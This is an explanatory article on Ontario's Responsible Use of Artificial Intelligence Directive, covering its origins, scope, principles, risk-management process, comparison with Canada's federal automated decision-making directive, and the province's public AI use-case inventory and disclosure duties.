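# Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive

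## What is the Directive, whom does it bind and where did it come from?

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* (the Directive) is a cabinet-level rule that sets requirements for transparent, responsible and accountable use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the Canadian province's ministries and provincial agencies. A provincial agency is a body that the province has set up to do public work outside a ministry, and that answers to one. The Directive took effect on December 1, 2024. The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement (the Ministry) is responsible for it.

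The Directive's introduction describes the risks that prompted it. Officials may be unable to tell how an AI system arrived at a result, which makes errors hard to find and decisions hard to dispute. A system may carry existing biases into decisions about who gets a benefit. People also tend to trust automated output over better evidence from other sources (automation bias). The government responded with a single central approach to managing such risks, from the design or purchase of a system until a ministry retires it.

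The Directive is part of the Trustworthy AI Framework, the set of AI policies and guidance that the province began in 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* lists two other parts: the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (the 2024 Act), which allows regulations on AI across the public sector, and a public inventory of the ministries' AI use cases.

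### A cabinet rule, not a statute

Management Board of Cabinet is a committee of ministers. Under the Government of Ontario's *Management Board of Cabinet Act* (1990), it has a chair, a vice-chair and four to seven other cabinet members. The Act lets the committee set policies and procedures for running any part of the public service efficiently, and issue any directives it considers necessary for its duties. The full cabinet may amend or revoke anything the committee does.

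The legislature therefore never voted on the Directive, and ministers can change or withdraw it without a bill. It is still binding inside government. Every employee of a ministry or provincial agency must follow it, and deputy ministers and agency heads must see that their organizations carry it out. The Government of Ontario's *Agencies and Appointments Directive*, a companion rule, states that officials have "no discretion to depart" from the principles and requirements of such a directive. However, *Sharing government directives and policies*, a government web page that lists many of its directives, warns the public not to use the posted copies to determine legal rights and obligations.

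The Secretary of Management Board of Cabinet, the committee's senior official, may issue operational policies that are consistent with the Directive. Under the agencies directive, such policies carry the same weight as that directive. The Directive has no equivalent sentence, but it instructs employees to follow the policies, guidance and standards that further define their duties.

### Who and what falls within it

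The Directive applies to all ministries and all provincial agencies. They must manage risk when they seek to use AI to develop or deliver a government policy, program or service, or to make decisions for one. This duty applies however they obtain the tool, whether they buy it from a vendor, build it themselves or use a public chatbot on the web. On this wording, the duty covers a policy team that uses a free public chatbot to help design a program.

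The Directive defines an AI system as a machine-based system that draws inferences from its input to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The Directive credits the 2024 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The 2024 Act uses nearly the same wording, as quoted in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The definition is broad enough that software can qualify even if it only scores or sorts files for a human reader and makes no decisions.

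The Directive does not bind municipalities, hospitals, universities, school boards or private companies. David Reevely (2021) asked in *To set rules for AI in government, Ontario has to decide what 'government' means* what counts as government work when contractors and arm's-length bodies provide so many services. Under the Directive, the answer depends on the institution. A vendor has no duties under it, but a ministry that uses the vendor's product must manage the risks of that use.

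The limits on whom the Directive binds can look odd in the case of AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into clinical notes. Supply Ontario, a provincial procurement agency, pre-qualified the vendors, and the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that the agency follow the Directive's principles in future AI purchases. The Directive does not bind the hospitals that use these tools, and they may also buy from vendors that Supply Ontario did not approve.

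The 2024 Act could close some of this gap. But Scassa, in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, points out that its AI duties depend on regulations, which may include or exclude hospitals and universities. Scassa saw "no obvious movement" on drafting those regulations. The Government of Ontario says only that it will continue to consult as it considers requirements for the broader public sector. Some outside bodies write their own rules. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026) took effect on July 23, 2026, and refers to principles that Ontario's privacy and human rights commissioners published that January.

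The Directive leaves it to operational policy and guidance to explain how its requirements apply to AI already in use on December 1, 2024. That includes Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website that the Ontario Public Service (OPS), the staff of the ministries, has approved. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that it became available to all staff in October 2024, though an appendix to the same audit gives the date as May 2024.

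In exceptional circumstances, a ministry or agency may ask for an exemption from all or part of the Directive, which ministers must approve. It must consult the Ministry while preparing the request, then give its reasons in a business case to Management Board of Cabinet. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Digital and Data Directive, 2021* (2021) has much the same procedure. The drafting is a little untidy, since the Directive lists approving exemptions among the duties of both Management Board of Cabinet and its Secretary. The Directive does not require anyone to publish an exemption.

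### From open data to a consultation on AI

Ontario's AI principles grew out of its open data program. The *Action plan* for Ontario from the Open Government Partnership, an international program in which governments make public commitments to openness, describes how this happened. The government held a public event on open data in 2019 and put early drafts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, in June 2020. The feedback showed a need for clearer guidance on responsible AI. In January 2021, the province extended its open data directive to cover algorithms.

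At that time the only such rule in Canada was the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which had been in force for federal institutions since April 1, 2019. In April 2021 the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, reported that no province had adopted a similar rule and wrote of an "extraordinary gap in public accountability", according to Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap*.

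The province's wider digital plan appeared at the end of that month; the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario dates the page, *Building a Digital Ontario*, to April 30, 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy* dealt mostly with matters such as internet access, skills, sharing government data, and protecting people's privacy and rights online, but it also promised a first provincial AI framework. BetaKit's *Ontario reveals digital strategy, plans to launch new data authority* reported that the government planned to release "beta" guidelines and principles that spring.

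A public consultation ran from May 7 to June 4, 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) sets out the three draft commitments on which it sought comment:

- **No AI in secret.** The government would be open about its use of algorithms to process applications, and people could contest a decision if an error occurred.
- **AI use Ontarians can trust.** Officials would assess AI in government services for risks and mitigate potential harm, with rules in place before anyone used the technology.
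- **AI that serves all Ontarians.** AI would serve the public good, vendors would meet high standards, and people who did not want to deal with an AI system would have another way to get the service.

Respondents worried about privacy and wanted to know when government was using algorithms and for what. They ranked continuous testing for bias and risk as the most important action under the second commitment. They also asked for a public list of the tools in use, which the Directive now requires. The Directive does not require independent review of AI tools or alternatives to AI-based services without a loss of quality, both of which respondents wanted.

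The privacy commissioner responded, as did the Law Commission in *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021). The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) is dated June 14, ten days after the consultation closed. It went to the head of the Ontario Digital Service, which was to review the responses and, according to Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*, report on them in July. The government promised to take action under each commitment in the fall. Reevely wrote in September that Kaleed Rasheed, the associate minister for digital government, was due to deliver rules that fall. The Directive came three years later.

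### The earlier principles and the final six

The GitHub drafts included transparency guidelines and six ethical principles, first in an "alpha" version and then in a "beta". An older version of the Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* describes the beta principles as building on scans of practice in New Zealand, the United States, the European Union and the OECD. They were not binding, but the government encouraged organizations to consider how far they could adopt them.

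The Government of Ontario's summary of feedback on the drafts refers to a memo from the Law Commission of Ontario and gives other comments without names. One commenter pointed out that the drafts never defined AI and asked whether computing a risk score for a person was an automated decision. Another wrote that people are held accountable, not technologies. A third objected to saying that systems should "align" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, because the law requires them to comply with it.

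The Directive also has six principles. The table pairs them with the earlier ones by content, using the alpha text for the comparison.

| Earlier principle | Nearest principle in the Directive | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent and explainable | AI use is transparent and meaningful explanations of decisions are made available | Same core; no mention of people challenging outcomes |
| Good and fair | AI use is human rights affirming and non-discriminatory | Names the Charter and the Ontario Human Rights Code; omits democratic values and labour rights |
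| Safe | AI is used in a safe, secure and privacy protective way | Adds privacy to the heading; omits a mechanism for halting a system |
| Accountable and responsible | AI use is accountable and responsible | Same name; a process for raising concerns in place of redress and periodic audit or peer review |
| Human centric | AI is used to benefit the people of Ontario | No separate principle; attention to users moves here, human oversight to accountability |
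| Sensible and appropriate | AI use is justified and proportionate, and AI systems used are reliable and valid | A test of need and performance; omits environmental effects and expert advice |

The final principles focus more on law and administration than the draft did. They cite statutes where the draft listed values, and they address whether a ministry needs AI at all. One commenter had similarly proposed starting from "a clear user need and public benefit". Some of what was cut from the principles appears elsewhere in the Directive. For example, the Chief Information Security Officer must act to stop activities that pose an imminent and significant security risk. The environmental language was not replaced, and the Auditor General of Ontario found no requirement in the Directive to evaluate energy use or carbon emissions.

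The three commitments became the framework's "strategic priorities", but the third is now weaker. The older framework page guaranteed processes to "challenge decisions made with the use of AI", while the Government of Ontario's current *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* promises processes to "learn more about decisions".

### From framework to Directive

Both versions of the page also describe an AI Expert Working Group, which advises the government on the framework and on responsible use of AI in the public sector. Its chair is Teresa Scassa, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa and whose comments on the missing regulations appear above. Five of the nine members, including Scassa, hold university posts. The other four come from the Vector Institute (a national AI institute), the Digital Governance Council,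 an AI company and a surgical technology firm. Ministers, rather than the group, approve the Directive.

In May 2023, the privacy commissioner and the Human Rights Commission jointly called for "robust and granular" rules on public-sector AI, as CTV News' *Ontario urged to develop 'guardrails' on public sector use of AI* reported. The Auditor General of Ontario dates publication of the framework to September 2023. The government had been building the framework in public since 2021 and added the Directive only in late 2024, so the 2023 date marks one stage of a growing collection of documents.

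In 2024 the government introduced Bill 194, which contained the 2024 Act. The Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) complained that the bill did not address human rights, public AI registries, risk categories or impact assessments. It noted that the government had already committed to many such principles in its framework and its beta principles. The Directive supplied some of what the submission had found missing, including risk levels and a published list of AI uses, but only for ministries and agencies.

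The Directive's immediate predecessor was the OPS AI Strategy of November 2024, titled "Industrialize Artificial Intelligence Across Ontario". Its four priorities were better services, AI skills among staff, shared technology across the OPS, and governance. The strategy was mainly a plan to expand the use of AI. The Directive followed within weeks and set conditions on that use.

### Was Ontario first, and did the text change in 2026?

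The Government of Ontario says the province was the first province or territory in Canada to establish "guardrails" for responsible AI use in the public sector. That is wrong if "guardrails" is read broadly. Since September 22, 2023, section 65.2 of Quebec's access-to-information law has required public bodies to tell people when they use personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. This duty covers a narrower subject than Ontario's Directive, but it is statute law and binds a wider range of public bodies, including municipalities, hospitals and schools.

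Ontario was not clearly the first to publish an AI strategy either. The Auditor General of Ontario found that, as of September 2025, Quebec and the federal government also had public AI strategies for their public sectors, and said only that Ontario was ahead of "many" other provinces and territories. Ontario appears to have been early, and perhaps first among the provinces, in requiring its ministries and agencies to follow a general risk-management process for all kinds of AI.

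The Directive's own text gives the date December 1, 2024, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), a joint letter with the privacy commissioner to the head of the OPS, places the release in the same month. *New Framework for Canadian AI Governance* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Torkin Manes, states that Ontario issued the Directive on January 7, 2026. That cannot be the date of first issue, because the Auditor General's staff had already tested AI projects against the Directive in an audit that ended in November 2025.

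It is less clear whether the government amended the text in January 2026. The posted version records no amendment, and the commissioners' letter of that month quotes its principles in the same words. The firm may have mistaken the date of a web page for the date of the rule. An amendment can't be ruled out, though, because the Auditor General of Ontario says the Directive requires AI systems to be trained and tested on representative data, and the posted text has no such clause. That requirement could come from an earlier version, but it more likely comes from internal guidance, because the Ministry's AI Playbook explains in detail how ministries are to meet each of the Directive's requirements.

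## What must a ministry or agency do to use AI?

Before an Ontario ministry uses AI in a policy, program or service, it must document the problem it wants to solve, decide whether using AI to solve it is justified, assess the risks and put controls in place. It must then monitor the system and report to the Ministry once a year. This process is AI risk management, and six principles guide officials' judgments throughout. The Directive describes the process briefly and leaves most of the detail to guidance.

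### The six principles

The Government of Ontario presents the principles as support for applying the Directive and for deciding whether to use AI. That sounds advisory. But the duty of deputy ministers and agency heads to carry out the Directive covers the principles too, and the Auditor General of Ontario reports that ministries must show how a proposed system complies with them. In practice, they come to this:

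1. Benefit: officials consider the people who will use the system and the people its results will affect, who may be different groups. They weigh the benefits against direct and indirect risks.
2. Justification and reliability: officials start from a well-defined problem and use no more AI than it calls for. The system must work as intended for as long as the ministry uses it.
3. Safety, security and privacy: officials protect personal and sensitive information, and collect or use it only where that is reasonable and proportionate.
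4. Human rights: officials look for possible discriminatory effects and ways to reduce them, with knowledge from affected communities, when they decide whether and how to use AI.
5. Transparency: officials inform the public and public servants about how a service uses AI, in a way that helps them understand its outcomes.
6. Accountability: people oversee and maintain the system continuously, and anyone inside or outside government has a ready way to raise concerns.

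Some principles cover less than their titles suggest. The safety principle deals only with data. In the joint letter on the Ontario Human Rights Commission's website, the privacy and human rights commissioners contrast it with their own version, which also covers physical and mental health, economic security and the environment. The transparency principle's title mentions meaningful explanations of decisions, but its text covers only information about how a service or process uses AI, which may not tell applicants why a ministry turned them down.

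### The five steps of AI risk management

The process follows the OPS's general method for managing risk, which defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. It therefore starts with objectives. If a ministry's only stated objective is faster processing, it may never identify wrongful refusals as a risk.

1. State objectives and establish context. The ministry documents the problem and determines whether using AI is justified.
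2. Identify risks. The Directive has no further instructions under this heading.
3. Assess risks. The ministry determines the risk level of the AI use.
4. Plan and take action. The ministry chooses and applies "risk-based proportional controls", meaning safeguards whose strictness matches the risk level.
5. Report and monitor. The ministry updates the assessment and reapplies controls as necessary. Its annual report to the Ministry covers its AI use cases and the risks it has identified, and the Ministry in turn reports to Management Board of Cabinet.

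The risk level depends on how the software is used. The same chatbot might be low risk when it summarizes a public report and high risk when it drafts refusal letters. The Directive does not define the levels, specify how many there are or list the controls that go with each. It also does not set a level at which a ministry must abandon a project.

AI risk management does not replace two assessments that ministries already had to do. A privacy impact assessment examines how an organization collects, uses and discloses personal information, and how likely and serious a privacy breach would be. A threat risk assessment looks for cybersecurity weaknesses before an IT system starts operating or changes significantly. A system could do well on both and still be wrong more often about some groups of people than others, which a ministry should catch through AI risk management. The Ontario Human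 Rights Commission has helped develop a human rights impact assessment for AI, but the Directive does not require ministries to use it.

### A hypothetical example: screening benefit applications

Suppose a ministry runs a home heating benefit that receives 40,000 applications a year, and applicants wait eleven weeks for an answer. The ministry wants a tool that reads each application and marks it "likely eligible" or "likely ineligible" for an officer, who makes the decision. This example and its figures are invented.

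**State objectives and establish context.** The ministry records the eleven-week wait and finds that officers can't read the files fast enough, so it goes ahead. If missing documents had caused most of the delay, a better form might have fixed it, and the ministry would have struggled to justify AI.

**Identify risks.** Staff run the tool on a year of old files for which they know the right answers. It wrongly marks 1,200 of 30,000 eligible applicants, or 4%, as likely ineligible. The error rate is 12% among the 3,000 eligible applicants with disabilities and about 3% among the rest. The Directive does not specifically require this comparison, but its human rights principle is a good reason to make it. Staff also note that the tool handles income data, and that busy officers may follow its marks without reading the files.

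**Risk assessment.** The Directive's wording allows different risk levels for the same use of AI. One manager might propose a low level because an officer decides every case, while another might propose a high level because a wrongful refusal could leave a household without enough money for heating in January and the errors fall most heavily on people with disabilities.

**Plan and take action.** The ministry rates the risk "high". It could make officers record their own view before they see the tool's mark, use the tool only to speed up approvals, or delay the launch until the vendor fixes the disparity. It could also decide that an afternoon of staff training is enough. A reviewer might well object that the training is not proportional, but the Directive has no list of measures to support the objection.

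After launch, staff track errors by group and count how often officers disagree with the tool. They reassess the tool when the vendor updates the model or the benefit rules change. The ministry includes the tool in its annual report and must also tell the public that it uses AI in these decisions.

### How a project gets approved

The Directive requires "IT and digital governance processes" to validate a ministry's risk management, but it does not name the bodies involved. The Auditor General of Ontario describes the process the Ministry has set up.

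Ministries use the AI Playbook and submit a completed AI Workbook with a proposed project. Their associate deputy ministers and chief information officers identify the need for AI, state the results they expect, assess the risks and help draft the Workbook.

The AI Executive Steering Committee, established in December 2024, then reviews the proposal. It assesses the project's risks, its fit with the OPS AI Strategy, and how the ministry will measure performance. It also considers whether the tool could work at a larger scale across government and what plans exist for wider use, so the committee both promotes and scrutinizes AI. If it endorses a project, the Information Technology Executive Leadership Council, which sets the government's overall IT priorities, decides whether to approve it. The last step is to track endorsed projects, but at the time of the audit the Ministry had not yet assigned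 roles or set timelines for doing so.

Guidance may fill some of the gaps in the Directive. Besides the rule on representative data, the audit lists two requirements on bias that are missing from the posted text: ministries should select products that can describe their reasoning or confidence, and they should test outputs with diverse users. If these also come from guidance, officials have more instructions than the Directive alone contains, and the ministry in the heating example would have had clear instructions to test its tool with a wide range of applicants.

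Provincial agencies follow the same five steps but must set up their own approval processes based on risk level. The Directive does not define the levels, so two agencies could send similar tools to very different approvers. Agencies must also keep records of their AI risk management, including risk assessments and the controls they applied, and report to the ministry that oversees them. The Directive does not set a matching record-keeping requirement for ministries, though they have general record-keeping duties.

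### Who is accountable?

Deputy ministers and agency heads have the main responsibility. They must set up processes to support the Directive and make sure their staff know their duties. Executives of the ministry or agency are accountable for managing the risks of a tool that serves a particular program, while the government's technology organizations are accountable for managing the risks of IT systems that many ministries share.

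Within the Ministry, the Associate Deputy Minister for Policy, Archives and Data maintains the Directive and must review it at least every two years, with the first review due by December 2026. The Corporate Chief Information Officer handles technical policies and advises ministries on where AI could be useful.

The Chief Information Security Officer identifies the security controls that AI systems need and ensures that ministries apply them, or that someone documents and accepts the remaining risk. The officer can stop activities that pose an imminent and significant security risk, but could not use this power to stop the heating tool merely because it was unfair to people with disabilities. The Directive gives no official an equivalent, explicit duty to halt an inaccurate or discriminatory system, although a deputy minister could presumably order it. Under the commissioners' principles,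 each institution would designate someone to pause or retire a system that produces unsafe or unreliable outputs.

### Does a person have to make the decision?

The Directive warns about automation bias, referring to reliance on AI "without sufficient human oversight", and its accountability principle includes "clear ongoing human oversight". But the principle concerns oversight of AI systems, not of each decision. A team that studies monthly accuracy reports would arguably provide that oversight, even if no one read individual files.

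When AI is involved in a decision, such as "determining eligibility for a government service or benefit," the special duties are to disclose the use of AI and to give people a way to ask about it. The directive's requirements section has no separate rule that a person must review an AI recommendation or make the final decision.

Under the Directive's explicit rules, the ministry could let its heating tool refuse applicants without an officer. It would still have to show that this was proportionate and consistent with the principles, and the steering committee might refuse to endorse it. The law behind a particular program might also require an official to decide. The commissioners go further in their own principles. They want a "human-in-the-loop" approach that allows people to intervene in real time, and they would let individuals opt out of high-risk automated decisions and have a person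 decide instead.

Human decision makers are not a complete safeguard, because they are subject to automation bias. In the heating example, suppose the tool marks 10,000 applications as likely ineligible, 1,200 of them wrongly. If officers overturn only 200 of the 10,000 marks, at least 1,000 eligible people lose the benefit, even though a human made every decision. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how officers review the tool's output and whether anyone measures how often they disagree with it.

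### How the federal directive differs

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is much more specific than Ontario's Directive. In the table, the federal rules on expert review, approval and human decisions come from the 2023 text.

| | Ontario's Directive | Federal directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI used to develop or deliver any policy, program or service | Automated systems, AI or not, that make or support decisions affecting a client's rights, privileges or interests |
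| Risk levels | Officials set a level, without definitions | Four levels, from a scored questionnaire |
| Controls | Officials choose them | A list for each level |
| Expert review | No specific rule | At least one expert at Levels II and III, two at Level IV |
| Approval | Internal governance processes; agencies create their own | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV |
| Human decision | No specific rule | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
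| Publishing the assessment | No duty | Mandatory before the system goes into use |

The federal government has since revised its directive. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts an American AI risk framework to Canada, gives June 24, 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. The rule on human decisions appears to have survived. The Government of Canada's proposed amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept it for the two highest impact levels. They would also have departments record each time a person overrode the system and use those records to find problems, which would help expose officers who approve everything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page last updated in May 2026, confirms that human involvement still increases with the impact level.

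The federal rules would cover the heating tool if a federal department used it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the activities in scope, which include reviewing benefit applications and recommending to an officer whether to approve or deny them. The department would have to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results.

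The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

That deduction can change whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose the heating tool has a risk score of 90, or 53%. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II, where the 2023 text allows decisions without direct human involvement. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question are also to pick the lowest-scoring option, so a department that knows less about its own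 system can get a lower risk score.

The federal directive also excludes brainstorming, drafting documents and chatbots that direct people to government websites, all of which could fall under Ontario's Directive. It exempts the Canada Revenue Agency as well. For AI outside the directive, federal departments rely on other policies and on guidance that is more like Ontario's approach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), for instance, bases the amount of consultation on the tool and its use, with more for high-risk projects that involve personal information.

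### Is Ontario's flexible approach better?

The best argument for this flexible approach is that Ontario applies one process to everything from a policy team's chatbot to a system that screens benefit claims. A single list of mandatory controls would be too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the screening system. Officials who know a program may also spot risks that a questionnaire misses, and they have no score that they might try to keep under a threshold. Flexible rules are easier to update, too. The Government of Ontario says that it will continue to adapt as AI evolves, and it can revise a playbook without going back to cabinet ministers. But detailed rules can also be updated, as the federal government has done several times with its directive since 2019.

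The case against the risk process is that the people who want a tool make the first judgment about how dangerous it is, with no published scale to hold them to. Two ministries could give the same tool different risk levels, and an outsider would have trouble finding out because neither has to publish its assessment. Global News reported in January 2026 that Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, said the government had only "high-level principles" while it worked on regulations. The Directive goes further than that by making a risk process mandatory, but her description is fair when it comes to human review of decisions.

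Ontario's approach seems sensible for low-stakes uses, but it leaves too much to the officials involved when AI is used in decisions about individuals. The province could fix that without copying the federal scoring system. The Directive's disclosure rules already single out AI involved in decisions that directly affect a member of the public, and Management Board of Cabinet could set a minimum standard of human review for the same category. A policy team that uses a chatbot to summarize reports would face no new requirements.

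## What is the public told, and can a person challenge a decision?

Ontario's ministries must publish a list of their AI use cases. They must also tell people who interact directly with AI, or whose cases it helps decide, that it is being used. Those people can ask for information, but they can challenge a decision only through the appeal routes that existed before the Directive.

### Who gets to know what?

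The Government of Ontario created three separate duties in the Directive: an internal report, a public list and a disclosure to the people affected.

The Directive requires an annual internal report on AI uses and risks, which goes to Management Board of Cabinet through the Ministry. This report is the fullest account of government AI that the Directive requires, but no one has to publish it.

Ministries must work with the Ministry to produce the public list. The Directive does not specify what the list must contain, when the first version was due or how often the government must update it.

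The disclosure duty applies when members of the public interact directly with a service that uses AI, such as a chatbot, or when AI is "involved in decision-making directly affecting a member of the public", such as deciding who is eligible for a benefit. In either case, the ministry must publicly disclose the AI as part of the process, service or program, and offer an accessible way to ask about it. The word "involved" extends the duty to cases in which an officer makes the final decision.

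In the invented heating benefit example, the internal report should mention the tool's higher error rate for applicants with disabilities, but the public list could describe the tool without mentioning that rate. The disclosure could be one sentence on the application form, or perhaps only on the program's website, since the Directive does not require ministries to notify each applicant. An applicant could ask for more information, but the Directive sets no deadline for a reply, and it refers to information about the use of AI in the program, not about how the tool marked that person's file.

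### What is in the public inventory?

The government published its list, the use case inventory, on December 1, 2025, exactly a year after the Directive took effect. The Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS*, the web page for the data file, gives June 9, 2026 as the date of the last update. On August 26, 2026, the Government of Ontario listed three use cases:

- The OPS Generative AI Assistant, which the Ministry launched on May 15, 2024, writes and summarizes text, generates images and answers questions. It can search the web and use files that staff upload.
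- REGi, short for Regulatory Intelligence, finds and counts the requirements in Ontario's nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations. The Ministry of Red Tape Reduction launched it on June 26, 2025.
- AI Assistant - Social Assistance is a chatbot that answers policy questions for more than 10,000 social assistance staff. The Ministry of Children, Community and Social Services launched it on December 19, 2025.

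The inventory has nine columns: name, lead ministry, description, launch date, AI capabilities, whether the system is autonomous, human involvement, users and data. The human involvement column is supposed to cover any decision-making tasks the AI performs and where people oversee it. All three entries have the same sentence there: "Human inputs a prompt and interprets the output." All three also have "No" under autonomy and list only government staff as users.

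That sentence could apply to almost any use of a chatbot. A social assistance client cannot learn from it whether a worker must check the assistant's answer against the official policy before acting on it. The inventory also has no column for risk level, test results or effects on the public.

The Government of Ontario promised more detail in an earlier list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page in its Data Catalogue that was online in May 2025. The page listed eight "AI assets". Six were farming tools, such as a fertilizer calculator, and two were COVID-19 screening tools. The government promised to describe each asset's potential impacts on Ontarians, the internal policies on its use and how it worked. But all six farming entries were marked as under review and not available to the public. None of the eight assets is in the new inventory.

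The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, the inventory's main page, lists its update frequency as "biannually". A Government of Ontario change log from July 2026 fits a twice-yearly schedule, with edits about seven months and one month earlier. The social assistance assistant launched 18 days after the first version of the inventory came out, so it must have been added later, probably in June, after staff had been using it for almost six months.

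### What does the inventory leave out?

The Directive has no exceptions to the duty to publish a list, but the inventory's web pages name several kinds of AI that the inventory excludes:

- AI in provincial agencies and the broader public sector
- sensitive uses, where disclosure would reveal information that should stay confidential for reasons such as security, law enforcement, privacy or commercial interests
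- emergency uses, which ministries should add once the emergency ends
- uses that the law forbids the government to disclose
- systems that follow set rules without learning or making complex decisions
- systems that ministries have not yet put into production.

Most of these exclusions are reasonable. Details of a fraud detection tool, for instance, could help people evade it. The government also requires experts, such as lawyers or cybersecurity staff, to identify and document sensitive uses in line with the exemptions in Ontario's freedom of information law. But the inventory gives no count of the uses it omits, so readers can't tell how complete it is.

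Excluding rule-following systems also means that a simple program with a mistake in its rules could wrongly refuse benefits to many people without appearing in the inventory.

The Directive's separate disclosure duty has none of these exclusions. As worded, it requires a ministry that keeps a sensitive tool used in eligibility decisions out of the inventory to still tell the public that AI is involved in those decisions, unless the ministry obtains an exemption.

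The Auditor General of Ontario listed six key AI systems as of September 2025. Only two appear to be in the inventory, and the exclusions clearly explain just some of the omissions.

| System | Auditor General's list, September 2025 | Inventory, August 2026 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Live since May 2024 | Probably the OPS Generative AI Assistant | The inventory's names omit vendors |
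| REGi | Live since June 2025 | Present | No difference |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Pilot with 500 staff; wide release due December 2025 | No separate entry | A pilot may not count as production, but a wide release would |
| Cyber Control Tower, a chatbot for staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions | Due December 2025 | Absent | Unclear; a delay or the exclusion for sensitive uses could explain it |
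| Document Verification Service, an online identity check | No launch date | Absent | Not in production at the time of the audit |
| Position Information Questionnaire, a tool that summarizes staff survey answers | Due October 2026 | Absent | Not yet in production |
| AI Assistant - Social Assistance | Absent | Present | The Auditor General listed only key systems |

It is fairly safe to infer that Copilot Chat and the OPS Generative AI Assistant are the same tool, because both date from May 2024 and staff had no other approved generative AI website.

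The absence of Copilot for Microsoft 365 and the Cyber Control Tower from the June update is harder to explain. If both launched on schedule in December 2025, the update should have included them unless an exclusion applied. The government may have counted the Microsoft 365 version as part of the general assistant, though that would be a loose reading of the entry, which does not mention a tool that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook.

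### Must clients know about the social assistance chatbot?

It is unclear whether the disclosure duty covers the social assistance assistant. Clients do not use it, so the public does not interact with it directly. The duty therefore applies only if the AI is "involved" in decisions about those clients.

According to the inventory, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from those passages. The documents include social assistance legislation, policies, procedures and guides to the IT systems. The inventory does not list client files among the assistant's data.

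Suppose a worker asks an AI assistant whether a one-time gift from a relative counts as income. The assistant wrongly says it does, and the worker cuts the client's payment. The ministry could argue that AI only helped the worker look up a rule, as a search engine or printed manual would, and that a person applied it. If every lookup required a disclosure, people might see so many AI notices that they stopped reading them.

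But the assistant's stated purpose includes supporting "consistent policy interpretation and application". If its interpretation is wrong, many workers could make the same mistake, and their clients would have no reason to suspect a common cause. The sensible reading is that the duty applies when staff use the assistant to work out eligibility or payment amounts, but not when they ask how to use a computer system.

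On that reading, the inventory entry alone probably does not meet the disclosure requirement. The Directive requires disclosure as part of the process, service or program, and someone applying for social assistance is unlikely to check a data catalogue first.

### What do provincial agencies publish?

Provincial agencies must publish their own lists and have the same disclosure duty as ministries. Their lists are hard to find, but the Financial Services Regulatory Authority of Ontario (FSRA), which oversees industries such as insurance and mortgage brokering, has one.

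FSRA's *Artificial intelligence (AI) use case inventory* lists one tool, the Decision Support Portal, which dates from February 2023. Staff use it to search outside websites and internal systems for information about people and businesses that hold or want a licence. The tool displays the results, and staff decide whether the applicant is suitable.

FSRA discloses the portal because its policy is to list AI with a "direct or supporting role in decision-making", as well as AI that the public uses directly. That policy supports a broad reading of "involved", which might well cover the social assistance assistant. However, the assistant explains general rules, while FSRA's portal gathers facts about a particular applicant.

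FSRA's list is also narrower than the Directive requires. FSRA says it uses "some AI tools" in its operations, but it lists only those that meet its two tests. The Directive requires agencies to publish a list of AI use cases, with no such limit. For example, an AI tool that helped staff draft internal policy would be a use case under the Directive but would not appear on FSRA's list.

The Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), which handles claims from injured workers, has a general AI notice on its privacy page. WSIB says it may use AI to review, summarize and analyze information that people provide, but not to make decisions about claims, benefits or business accounts. The notice cites the Directive but does not name any tools, so it can't replace a list of use cases.

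The Safety Mag's *AI chatbot will replace call centre jobs at WSIB, union alleges* describes a case study by the software company Guidewire in which WSIB's chief operating officer calls the technology "a co-pilot" for staff who decide complex claims. Such a tool can be involved in a decision without making it, so the disclosure duty would still apply. The general notice may satisfy that duty, but injured workers cannot learn from it whether AI summarized their own files.

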